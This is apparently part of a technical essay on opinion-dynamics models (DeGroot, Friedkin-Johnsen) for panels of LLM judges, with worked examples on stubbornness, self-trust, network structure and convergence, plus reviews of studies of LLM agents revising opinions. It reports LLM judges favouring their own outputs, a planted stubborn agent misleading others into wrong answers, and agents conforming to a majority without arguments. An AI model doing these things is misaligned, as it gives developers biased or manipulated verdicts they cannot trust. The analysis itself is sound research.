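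### Refusing for a while

A judge can also gain influence by refusing at first and compromising later. In *Intransigence or compromise*, Wang, Sennhed and colleagues (2026) study a series of discussions, each starting from the opinions the previous one produced. Every discussion follows Friedkin and Johnsen's model and ends with a vote, whose result is the median opinion. Members whose opinions differ from the median by more than a set threshold refuse to revise in the next discussion. The others are only partly stubborn and compromise.

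In one example, five members trust everyone equally. One starts at 1 and the other four at 0, and a member that compromises has a stubbornness of 0.1. If all five compromise throughout, they agree on 1/5, the plain mean. Under the voting rule, the lone member refuses to move in the first discussion and pulls the others up to 9/14, or about 0.64. It is then close enough to the median to compromise, and all five agree on 5/7, the mean of one rating of 1 and four of 9/14. Refusing to move in just one discussion raises the lone member's influence from 20% to about 71%.

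Wang and colleagues prove that the group always reaches consensus if the threshold is at least half the difference between the highest and lowest starting opinions. For A, B and C, half the difference is 1.5. With that threshold and a partial stubbornness of 0.5, C refuses for six discussions and then compromises, and the panel agrees on 7.81. If all three had compromised from the start, they would have agreed on 6.91. The rule gives outliers extra influence whether they are right or wrong, and here the outlier is the worst judge.

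### How self-preference can turn into refusal

In DeGroot's model, a judge that trusts only itself never revises its ratings. Self-preference can push a judge toward this extreme. If a developer bases the trust matrix on how often each judge picks its own answers, a judge that favours its own work gets too much self-trust.

Suppose that C keeps a share s of its trust and splits the rest equally between A and B, which still give C 0.1 each. If C's influence is π, the other two have 1 − π between them, and the eigenvector equation for C is

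π = 0.1 × (1 − π) + sπ,

which gives

π = 0.1 / (1.1 − s).

| C's self-trust, s | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's influence | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Modest self-preference adds the most influence when a judge already trusts itself heavily. Raising self-trust from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 3 percentage points to C's influence, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 17.

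Only differences in self-trust change the result. If every judge halved the trust it gives to others and kept the rest for itself, their influences would stay the same and the ratings would converge more slowly. High self-trust can help when the right judge has it. With self-trust of 0.74 for A, 0 for B and 0.04 for C, and the rest of each row divided in the original proportions, the panel would reach the best possible weights. The problem in the example is that A and C both have self-trust of 0.6.

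A judge's self-trust can change from one item to the next. Jia, MirTabatabaei and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, combine DeGroot's averaging with a process in which people set their self-trust to match the influence they had on the previous issue. C had an influence of 0.20 on the first item, so it would lower its self-trust from 0.6 to 0.20 on the next. If all three judges did this and kept dividing the rest of their trust in the same proportions, C's influence would drop to 0.13 on the second item and eventually to about 0.12, closer to the 0.08 that its accuracy justifies. The process would not correct a judge with a self-trust of 1, because that judge gets all the influence and its self-trust would therefore stay at 1.

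The effect of high self-trust also depends on the model. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* discusses a common version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model that sets each judge's stubbornness equal to its self-trust. With the example's self-trust values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, the judges' ratings settle at 6.26, 6.83 and 8.48. C has much less effect on the others than a judge that never revises, but the panel never agrees.

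### When is it right to refuse?

The most reliable judge gains influence when it is more stubborn than the others. If all three judges are only slightly stubborn, their final ratings are close together, and each judge's influence is roughly proportional to its eigenvector weight times its stubbornness. In the example, A would have to be about 2.5 times as stubborn as B and 3.7 times as stubborn as C for the panel to reach the best weights. Neither model makes the most reliable judge the most stubborn. C could be stubborn because it has checked the item carefully or because it can't recognise its own mistake.

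A judge also has to know that it is unusually good before it can justify ignoring the others. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* analyzes predictions by 2,231 players and reports that a player who could see nine other randomly chosen assessments should have ignored them only if that player ranked in the top 5%. Only six players did better than the whole crowd. These figures are for random groups. Friends' opinions may be correlated, according to the same source, in which case they would add less.

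Even so, Lehrer and Wagner's charge of dogmatism goes too far. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has defended "epistemic egoism without apology", and one can argue that a judge who disagrees with an equal has no reason to revise its rating without independent evidence about who is wrong. A judge can also respond to a surprising disagreement by trusting the other judge less instead of changing its rating. This is the sensible response for A if it has run the code that C only read.

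A judge may also be right to refuse when averaging would make the result less accurate. The plain mean of the three ratings is less accurate than A's rating alone, so A should refuse to join a panel that weights its judges equally.

Accurate judges have a further reason to keep their ratings when other judges share errors. In the earlier panel of five, three related judges passed 30 flawed items that the other two correctly failed. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and all five trust one another equally, they agree on 0.6 after one round, which rounds to a unanimous pass. If the two accurate judges keep their ratings and the others revise, all five end at 0, which is correct. If nobody revises, the vote is still three to two for the wrong verdict, but the split is visible and a developer can send those items to a person.

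A consensus hides this kind of warning. After enough rounds of DeGroot averaging, A, B and C all report 6.91, and those ratings don't show that the judges started three points apart. A developer can easily keep the first ratings to see which items the judges originally disagreed on.

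## Does connecting the judges more densely help?

Adding links between judges usually helps them agree sooner, but can make the rating they agree on better or worse. A link means that one judge sees another's rating and gives it some trust. In the example, A and B each give a tenth of their trust to C, the least reliable judge. The table shows what happens if we cut one or both of these links and give the freed trust to A.

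| Who listens to C | Final rating | Error variance | Disagreement left after each round | Final rating of A and B if C never revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.91 | 0.99 | 50% | 9.00 |
| A only | 6.73 | 0.87 | 52% | 9.00 |
| Neither | 6.33 | 0.89 | 60% | 6.33 |

Cutting B's link to C makes the panel more accurate and barely slows it down. Cutting A's link to C as well is slightly worse than cutting only B's, because C then has no influence, and even an unreliable judge's rating is useful when it gets a small weight. If C never revises its rating, A and B's final ratings change only if both links are cut.

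### Agreement, speed and the final rating

A few links between judges can ensure agreement as well as many, because agreement depends on which judges ignore the rest of the panel. A group is closed if its members trust no one outside it. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) shows that, unless the ratings keep cycling, each closed group that contains no smaller closed group settles on its own rating, and every other judge ends up with a mixture of those groups' ratings. The judges are therefore certain to agree only if there is just one such group.

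If neither A nor B trusts C, as in the last row of the table, and C trusts only itself, there are two closed groups. A and B settle at 6.33 while C stays at 9. If A starts giving C even a little trust, A and B no longer form a closed group. Both eventually move to 9, so the new link makes all three judges agree, but on the worst judge's rating.

How quickly the judges agree depends on the eigenvalues of the trust matrix. When the judges average their ratings, some patterns of disagreement shrink without changing shape, and the factor that multiplies such a pattern each round is an eigenvalue. Complete agreement has an eigenvalue of 1, because averaging identical ratings changes nothing. The other two eigenvalues of the example's original trust matrix are 0.1 and 0.5. The gap between A and B shrinks to a tenth of its size each round, from 1 point to 0.1 and then 0.01. C's distance from the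 other two soon shrinks by only about half each round, which is why agreement takes as long as it does.

The pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly determines how long the whole panel takes to agree, so theorists measure speed by the second-largest eigenvalue, ignoring minus signs. The closer it is to 1, the more slowly the judges agree.

Homophily, the tendency to link mostly to one's own kind, is one cause of a large second eigenvalue, according to *How Homophily Affects Diffusion and Learning in Networks* (2008). Suppose a panel has two model families of equal size. Each judge gives 95% of its trust to its own family and 5% to the other, divided equally among the judges in each. The second-largest eigenvalue is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the gap between the two families' average ratings shrinks by only 10% a round. If each judge instead divided its trust equally between the families,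 the gap would disappear after one round. Both panels would end at the plain mean of the starting ratings.

### Links to judges that never revise

If one judge never revises its rating and the others keep averaging, every judge it can reach eventually converges to its rating, so more links among them can only change how soon this happens. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, model members who average the opinions of those they see. They compare a ring, where each member sees only two neighbours, with a complete network, where everyone sees everyone else. With 11 members, one of whom never revises, the others' distance from that member's opinion halves about every 7 rounds in the complete network and every 17 rounds on the ring.

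If two judges never revise their ratings, links also affect the final ratings. Suppose A stays at 6 and C at 9, so B ends at 6.5, as before. A fourth judge, D, joins the panel, but the other judges give its ratings no weight. If D divides its trust between itself and C, it ends at 9, whatever its first rating was. If D instead splits the trust it places in other judges equally between B and C, it ends at 7.75, halfway between 6.5 and 9.

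| Judges D listens to, besides itself | Final rating of D | Error variance of D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| B and C | 7.75 | 3.24 |
| A and C | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| A | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| A and B | 6.25 | 0.90 |

If D initially takes input only from C, adding a second link makes D more accurate. If D initially takes input only from A, adding a link to B helps slightly, but adding a link to C makes D less accurate. The number of links alone is therefore a poor guide to D's accuracy.

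Ghaderi and Srikant explain such mixtures with the random walk from the previous section. D's final rating depends on how likely a token that starts at D is to reach A before C. When D listens to B and C, the token is equally likely to move to either. From B, it reaches A before C with probability 5/6. A's rating therefore has a weight of 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12 in D's final rating, and C's has the remaining 7/12.

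They also compare the network to an electrical circuit. Judges that never revise are like batteries that fix the voltage at their points in the circuit, and the other judges' final ratings are like the voltages in between. If two judges stood in a line between A and C, and each trusted its neighbours equally, their final ratings would be 7 and 8. A partly stubborn judge, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, is like a battery with internal resistance.

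Cutting a direct link to a bad judge may not help if another judge passes on its rating. If B shifts the tenth of its trust that it gave C to D, and D trusts only C and itself, B still ends at 6.5. If D instead trusts B and C equally, B ends at 6.27 and D at 7.64. B's own trust is the same in both cases, so its final rating improves because of D's added link to B.

A panel can also settle faster when more of its judges keep their ratings fixed. When C alone does so, the gap between B's rating and its final value shrinks by only about 10% a round. When A does too, the gap shrinks by 60% a round, but the judges never reach the same rating.

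### Influence in large panels

If everyone revises, a large panel should be able to average away its members' independent errors. In Golub and Jackson's model, each person starts with an estimate equal to the truth plus an independent error that averages zero and has at least some fixed minimum variance. They prove that the group's final opinion approaches the truth as the group grows if, and only if, the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

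To see why, suppose every judge has error variance v and the largest influence any judge has is s. The error variance of the final rating is v times the sum of the squared influences, which lies between s²v and sv. If s shrinks to zero, so does the error variance. If one judge always keeps a tenth of the influence, the error variance can't fall below 0.01v, however many judges join.

In a star network, one judge, the hub, exchanges ratings with all the others, and the others exchange ratings only with the hub. Take 21 judges, each of which keeps half of its trust for itself and splits the other half equally among the judges it is linked to. If π is the hub's influence, the eigenvector equation is

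π = 0.5π + 0.5 × (1 − π),

so π is 0.5. The other 20 judges share the remaining half, with 1/40 each. If each judge has an error variance of 1, the final rating has an error variance of

0.5² + 20 × (1/40)² = 0.26.

If every judge had equal influence, it would be 1/21, or about 0.05. The star is therefore about as accurate as the plain mean of four independent judges. The next table shows the same trust rule applied to a ring and a complete network.

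| Network of 21 judges | Links | Second-largest eigenvalue | Rounds to halve disagreement | Largest influence | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 210 | 0.475 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Ring | 21 | 0.978 | 31 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Star | 20 | 0.500 | 1 | 50% | 0.26 |

The complete network has ten times as many links as the ring but reaches the same rating. The star has one fewer link than the ring and its judges agree about 30 times as fast, but its error variance is more than five times as large, so faster agreement does not reliably indicate a more accurate rating. A sparse network can also become impractically slow as it grows. For example, a ring of 42 judges would need about 124 rounds to halve its disagreement.

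The star would be the best arrangement if the hub were accurate enough to justify its influence. If the judges' errors are independent, giving the hub half the influence is right when its error variance is a twentieth of each other judge's. A developer who builds a star around a trusted judge is betting that this judge is much better than the rest.

When links run both ways and judges trust everyone they are linked to equally, a judge's influence is proportional to its number of links. A large panel is then accurate unless one judge has too large a share of the links. Unequal trust can make a dominant judge harder to spot. Suppose that each outer judge in a star gives the hub just 1% of its trust and keeps the rest for itself, while the hub gives away only 0.1% in total. The hub's influence is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, because influence depends on how much trust the hub receives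 relative to how much it gives.

A judge can dominate a panel even when few of the other judges trust it directly. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, the judges stand in a line, and each gives most of its trust to the one before it and the rest to the one after it. The first judge, with none before it, keeps most of its trust for itself. If these shares are 80% and 20%, the first judge has about 75% of the influence in a long line, although only the second judge trusts it directly. The final rating has an error variance of 0.6, however many judges are added at the far end.

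Golub and Jackson give conditions that rule out these problems as a group grows. Small groups must not receive vastly more trust than they give out, and they must not confine their trust to a tiny part of the network. Mossel and Tamuz find that more equal networks also tend to learn better in models with very different rules, including some with fully rational members. Golub and Jackson's conditions are not exact, and Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, says that nobody knows a condition that is both exact and easy to interpret. He adds that much remains unknown about nonlinear rules, such as taking the median.

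Shared errors limit what any network can achieve. If every two of the 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.4, the error variance would be 0.56 for the star and 0.43 for the other two networks. When some judges' errors are more closely related than others', equal influence is no longer the best choice either. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* gives the best influences as

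y = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1),

where Σ is the table of the judges' error variances and covariances and 1 is a list of ones. With independent errors, this is the same as inverse-variance weighting.

### When fewer links make a group more accurate

Some research on scientific communities seems to make a stronger case for sparse networks. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) found that groups whose members see fewer of one another's results can be more likely to reach the truth, although they take longer.

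Zollman begins with four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each researcher tries the treatment they consider more promising, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better but both tests come out slightly against it, with results that have a probability of 0.4 if it is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

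If everyone sees both results, Bayes' rule lowers the four probabilities to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again and the group never discovers its mistake. This happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only its own result, its probability would have been 0.56 and it would have continued testing.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in three networks: a ring, a complete network and a "wheel", which is a ring with one member linked to everyone. In 10,000 runs at each size, the ring was the most likely to settle on the better treatment, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest to settle and the ring the slowest. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. In the six-researcher networks, the share of possible links present predicted success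 better than any other common measure of the network. Sparse links kept a misleading result from reaching everyone at once, so someone was more likely to go on testing the better treatment.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman's treatments had success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which are very hard to tell apart. For groups of ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the better rate was 0.51 and disappeared from 0.525 upwards. The advantage was larger with smaller batches of data, because these are more often misleading.

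Larger groups also gained less from sparse links. With Zollman's original success rates and 100 researchers, the ring found the better treatment in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network succeed more often in Zollman's model, so the advantage of sparse links may persist but be too small to detect. Sparse links are clearly worth considering only when the problem is hard, the group is small and data are scarce.

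Even then, there may be better remedies. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to withhold data from people who already have too little. Researchers could instead require more evidence before abandoning a treatment, or some of them could keep testing it even when it looks worse. Densely connected networks do better in related models where researchers often try the option they consider worse, or where biased members try to mislead the group.

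*The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) gives another reason why links can reduce experimentation. People who see more of others' results have less reason to run their own experiments. More links therefore spread knowledge better but can lead the group to produce less of it. In the paper's model, the overall benefit per person in large random networks still never falls as connectivity rises, although it eventually levels off when people are moderately unsure which option is better.

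### Gathering evidence and averaging ratings

Zollman's result doesn't directly apply to a panel that averages ratings. In DeGroot's model, each judge starts with one rating and no new information arrives. The links only determine how the starting ratings mix, so a ring and a complete network reach the same result if all judges have equal influence in both. In Zollman's model, every round can bring new data, and people's beliefs determine which data they collect. The group makes a permanent mistake when everyone stops testing the better treatment, which sparse links make less likely.

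The two models also differ on the effect of a judge at the centre of a network. Under repeated averaging, the star is inaccurate because the hub has too much influence. In Zollman's simulations, success was not correlated with how unequally the links were distributed, and the complete network, whose members all have the same number of links, did worse than the wheel, which has a hub.

The effect of refusing to revise an opinion also depends on whether the person or judge keeps gathering evidence. A researcher who stubbornly keeps testing a good treatment produces data that can eventually convince the others. Golub and Jackson note that, in models of this kind, one such person for each option can be enough for the whole group to learn which is best, as long as the network is connected. A judge that only repeats its first rating adds no evidence, but repeated averaging can still pull every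 other judge to that rating.

A panel that scores an essay from the text alone is closer to the averaging model. Judges that can run code or look up citations are closer to Zollman's researchers, because an early report that the code works might persuade the others not to run it. A developer can prevent this without removing any links by having each judge finish its own checks before it sees the other ratings.

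## Do language models revise their ratings as these theories assume?

Language models revise their ratings only partly as these theories assume. When they read one another's opinions, they usually move closer together, sometimes at the speed DeGroot's model predicts. But their final opinions often depend less on their starting opinions than on the language model's existing bias towards a particular view, which neither DeGroot's model nor Friedkin and Johnsen's includes. In some experiments a single stubborn participant misled most of the group, while in others stubborn participants made up a tenth of the group and hardly moved the average.

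This evidence is indirect because the models, which these studies call agents, answered questions or discussed topics such as vaccines, and none scored other models' outputs as a panel of judges would.

### Discussions that fit Friedkin and Johnsen's model

The strongest support comes from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026). Groups of four, six or eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The questions tested common sense or asked which software tool suited a task. Each agent first answered alone, and in every later round it read its neighbours' messages and gave a new probability for each option. One agent in each group defended a wrong answer throughout. The researchers fitted Friedkin and Johnsen's model to the probabilities afterwards, and the agents did not apply any equation themselves.

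The fitted model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in those probabilities, depending on the language model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B followed the theory closely, and Ministral-3-14B followed it least closely.

These figures probably make the theory look better than it is. An agent's opinion usually changes little from one round to the next, so the opinion itself is easier to predict than the change. Abedini and colleagues note that discussions tend to settle in fewer than ten rounds, which may have left little change to predict in the final rounds. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, applied a stricter test to other models and another task by scoring predictions of the change from each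 round to the next. Friedkin and Johnsen's model explained only 30% to 37% of the variation in these changes, even in the discussions used to fit it.

The theory did better at predicting where a stubborn agent does the most damage. Suppose an ordinary agent's final opinion puts a weight of 0.8 on its neighbours' opinions, split equally among them, and 0.2 on its own first opinion. The middle column of the table gives the stubborn agent's resulting share of the average final opinion in a group of six. The last column gives the share of ordinary agents in the six-agent experiments that switched from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions the group answered correctly when no agent was stubborn.

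| Position of the stubborn agent | Share of the final opinion in theory | Agents that switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 83% | 65% |
| Complete network | 54% | 33% |
| Outer member of a star | 40% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order of their values can be compared, and that order is the same in both. But the stubborn agent persuaded a majority only when it was the hub. In the other two arrangements most agents did not switch, whereas in DeGroot's model all of them would eventually have done so.

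How well the theory fits also depends on the language model. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of the same model discussed a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds. Their starting stances ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, and a separate program scored the sentiment of each message. DeGroot's model fitted DeepSeek V3 best, with a total error of 0.009, and Mistral Large worst, with 1.10. These totals do not account for how much the opinions moved, so a group that settled quickly would be easier to fit.

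The researchers also ran discussions in which each agent's first opinion stayed in its prompt. The estimated average stubbornness ranged from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini, so the agents' first opinions only weakly influenced their later ones.

### When a tenth of the agents refuse to revise

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reached a very different result by measuring single revisions, then using them to simulate large groups. Each of eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, saw a chat in which it appeared to have already given the probability that a claim was true. The model then read another agent's probability, and Dhayalkar calculated its revised one from the probabilities it assigned to each possible digit of its answer. The 45 claims included facts, open questions and common misconceptions, such as that goldfish have a three-second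 memory. Dhayalkar used 73,080 measurements across the eight models to derive revision rules for each model, then applied the rules to 10,000 simulated agents for 30 rounds.

Fixing 10% of the simulated agents at a probability of 0.95 moved the population's average by at most 0.15. Repeated averaging would produce a much larger shift. If each of the other agents moves halfway towards one random neighbour per round, and a tenth of those neighbours are fixed at 0.95, the gap between the other agents' average and 0.95 shrinks by 5% a round. An average that starts at 0.5 would reach about 0.85 after 30 rounds.

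The stubborn agents had a much larger effect on agreement. The share of runs that ended in consensus dropped from 90.7% to 16.7% with the rules for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 100% to zero with those for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this drop may come from the definition of consensus, which required the final probabilities to have a standard deviation below 0.12. If the stubborn agents are included in that calculation, a population fails the test even when the other 90% agree exactly on 0.5, because the standard deviation is then 0.135. The others would have to agree on a value above 0.55 to pass. This would explain why agreement fell much less for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, whose simulated populations usually ended up believing even the false claims.

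The two studies differ in so many ways that their results don't directly contradict each other.

| | Abedini and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the right answer from several options | Give the probability that one claim is true |
| Models | Six, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini | Eight, with at most 9 billion parameters |
| Messages | Answers with written reasoning | A probability in a set form of words |
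| Stubborn agents | One in a group of four to eight | Up to 10% of 10,000 |
| Evidence on stubborn agents | Real discussions | Simulations based on single exchanges |
| Main measure | Correct agents that switched to a wrong answer | Average probability and its spread |

In a complete group of six, each ordinary agent hears only five neighbours, and one of them is the stubborn agent, which can argue its case every round. In the simulations, an agent meets a stubborn neighbour in about one round out of ten and learns only a number. The measures also differ in sensitivity. If an agent's probability for the right answer falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the agent may count as having switched, but an average changes very little. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

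### A pull towards the model's own view

One likely reason for the small effect of stubborn agents is that the others were also responding to something besides their neighbours. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested this by adding a fixed opinion b to Friedkin and Johnsen's model:

x(t + 1) = λ_avg W x(t) + λ_0 x(0) + λ_b b.

The three λ weights sum to 1. The first two terms are Friedkin and Johnsen's, and the third pulls every agent towards b. The researchers estimated b separately for each combination of language model and topic.

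Groups of 30 agents built on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 posted messages about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Adding the fixed opinion, b, reduced the error in predicting a group's average by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. For Gemma on climate change, the error rose slightly. The weight on b was between 0.17 and 0.37. Adding stubbornness made almost no difference, because the weight on an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04. For some combinations of model and topic, a version in which the agents ignored one another predicted best.

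The low stubbornness is surprising, since the prompts kept reminding the agents of their assigned stance. The way the researchers measured opinions may partly explain it. They scored each agent's instructions until it first posted, and its posts after that. If the scoring program rated instructions and posts differently, the switch would look like a drift away from the agent's first opinion. Probine and colleagues warn that the fixed opinion may combine several effects, including the influence of prompts and flaws in the scoring.

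Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found similar results with a different model and scoring method. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, 20 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The prompts specified how much weight the agents should give themselves and their neighbours, so the researchers could calculate the consensus that DeGroot's model predicts. The agents usually came close to agreeing, but not on the predicted opinion. When the researchers sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Discussions of Bitcoin tended to move against it, even when most agents started in favour, while those on veganism tended to move in favour.

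A pull of this kind would greatly affect a panel of judges. Suppose A, B and C have similar training that favours a rating of 5 for the example item. In each round, every judge puts a weight of 0.8 on the weighted average given by its row of the trust matrix and 0.2 on the rating of 5. All three ratings move towards 5, although none of them started below 6. The combined weight of the starting ratings falls to 51% after three rounds and 11% after ten, so A's influence eventually disappears, however much the others trust it.

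The same pull toward the built-in opinion reduces a stubborn judge's influence, much as stubbornness in the other judges would. If C never revises its 9 while A and B revise as described, A and B settle at 6.14, whereas without the pull they would reach 9. C's rating has 29% of the weight in the 6.14, and the built-in opinion has the other 71%. With the weights that Probine and colleagues estimated, if 10% of the agents in a well-mixed group never revise, they would have at most about 9% of the weight in the group's final opinion. That is consistent with the small shifts in Dhayalkar's simulations.

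The pull helps only when the built-in opinion is right. Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents, none of them stubborn, for eight rounds. On false claims, groups built on Llama-3.1-8B ended with an average probability of 0.14, while those built on Gemma-3-4B ended at 0.79. If all the judges on a panel share a built-in mistake, discussion can move them closer to it even when some started with the right rating.

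### What the links between agents still control

Although the final opinions did not match DeGroot's model, the speed of agreement did. Yazici and colleagues compared the number of rounds it took for disagreement to halve with the number predicted from the second-largest eigenvalue of the trust matrix, λ₂:

rounds to halve disagreement = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|).

An eigenvalue of 0.8 gives 3.1 rounds, and one of 0.9 gives 6.6. The measured times followed this curve closely, and groups with more links agreed faster. The final opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.083 when the prompt stated the self-weights and 0.165 when it did not.

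The title of Dhayalkar's paper is therefore too strong. In the simulations, connectivity by itself explained none of the variation in the population's final average, but in DeGroot's model, too, the ring and the complete network reached the same rating and differed only in speed. The results conflict more clearly with DeGroot's model in that the starting average often mattered little. Under the rules for the two smallest models, populations that started at an average of 0.3 reached the same final average as those that started at 0.7.

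The real groups of 12 support a narrower version of the claim. Changing the network, for example from a ring to a star, moved the final probability a model gave to false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. A developer who wants better verdicts should therefore probably choose the models before the links between them. The network matters more when a stubborn agent is at the hub of a star. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, such an agent misled about twice as many agents as a stubborn agent in a complete network did.

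Links also show only what an agent could read, which may differ from what it uses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, argue that an agent with limited attention relies mostly on its most prominent sources. They give each source a score that combines how much of it the agent sees with how central it is in the network. The source's influence is proportional to that score raised to the power 1/β, where β is the width of the agent's attention.

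| Score of the source | Influence if β = 0.3 | Influence if β = 1 | Influence if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 50% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 20% | 29% |

Liu and colleagues prove that when attention is narrow and most agents have the same top source, even a huge group can be worth no more than eight independent members. Very wide attention makes every member count equally only if all links run both ways and every member has the same number of links. In their experiments, software uses the formula to choose which messages each agent sees, so the experiments can show what narrow attention would do to a group, but not how narrow a language model's attention is when it sees all the messages.

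### Ratings that leave the starting range

Neither averaging nor Friedkin and Johnsen's model can produce a result above the highest opinion or below the lowest. Language models often go outside that range, in both directions. Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each copy gave probabilities for its top five candidates, then read one other copy's answer and revised its own, for five rounds. In one case using Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease, COVID, rose to 0.93, although no copy had started that high.

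The probability of the correct disease went outside the starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of the Llama runs, 23% of the Qwen3-32B runs and 27% of the gpt-oss-20b runs. With a threshold of 0.02, this happened in about 75% of runs for all three models, but random variation alone could produce that. Each run has three starting values and 15 later ones. If all 18 varied at random around the same level, the highest would be one of the later values 83% of the time.

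Pokharel and Dantu explain the larger movements with a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion that pulls an agent toward it in every round. The previous model also has a fixed opinion, but here each agent has its own. To test this explanation, they estimated the anchors from two runs of a case and used them to predict the changes in a third.

| Model | Variation explained, averaging only | Variation explained, with anchors |
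|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | −0.94 |

A negative value means the prediction was worse than assuming the average change every time. The anchors therefore helped on average only with Llama, and the researchers acknowledge that their positive result depends on that one model. The test also covered only ten cases.

Dhayalkar found similar behaviour in smaller models. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of revisions fell outside the range between the agent's own probability and the one it had just read. Between 5% and 24% moved away from the other agent's probability, as when an agent at 0.5 reads 0.8 and drops to 0.4. The models also changed their probabilities when they received no message, so some of these moves were probably not reactions to the other agent. After revisions that merely followed this drift were excluded, 4%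 to 38% fell outside the range.

Leaving the range is sometimes correct. Suppose that a pass and a fail are equally likely beforehand, and two judges with independent evidence each give a 70% probability of a pass. Each judge's evidence multiplies the odds of a pass by 7/3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. Averaging would keep both judges at 70%, ignoring the extra support from a second independent judgment. But copies of the same model reading the same symptoms have little independent evidence, so their agreement is much less reason to become more confident.

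### Conformity and tipping points

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that a small difference in the starting majority can decide which side a whole group of agents ends on. In an averaging model, by contrast, a slightly larger majority has a slightly larger effect. The researchers tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw which side every other agent supported and then chose a side itself. It received no arguments and had no memory of earlier steps.

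If m is the share of agents supporting one side minus the share supporting the other, the probability that an agent picked the first side closely followed

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here β measures how strongly the agents conform, and h measures their own preference. When β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent picks the side it prefers 69% of the time if the group is evenly split, but only 17% of the time if 80% of the group supports the other side. A large group moves to the preferred side if less than about 71.5% of its members support the other side at the start. If more do, about 94% of the group ends up on the other side, and the group stays there for a long time.

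A group can get stuck on the side it does not prefer only when conformity is strong compared with preference. With β at 2, h must be below about 0.27. By this standard, groups could get stuck for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. Simulations that started with 95% of the agents on the side they did not prefer mostly matched the theory.

Stubborn agents can push a group past the tipping point, so that its choice stays changed after they leave. In one test, 35 of them joined 50 ordinary agents choosing between two views on how to classify sex and gender. The ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back when the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's choice only temporarily. The paper warns that small numbers of such agents can shift a group, but 35 out of 85 is 41%, equivalent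 to more than one judge on a panel of three.

The agents in this experiment could choose only between two sides. The experiment is closer to a panel whose judges give pass-or-fail verdicts and see the current count than to one whose judges exchange scores and reasons.

### Good reasons or pressure?

A panel should become more accurate when agents revise in response to a good argument, but it may not when they give in to repetition or to the majority. The conformity experiment shows that agents can change sides without hearing any argument. Following a majority could be reasonable if the agents were independent, but these were copies of the same model with the same information, so their votes added little evidence.

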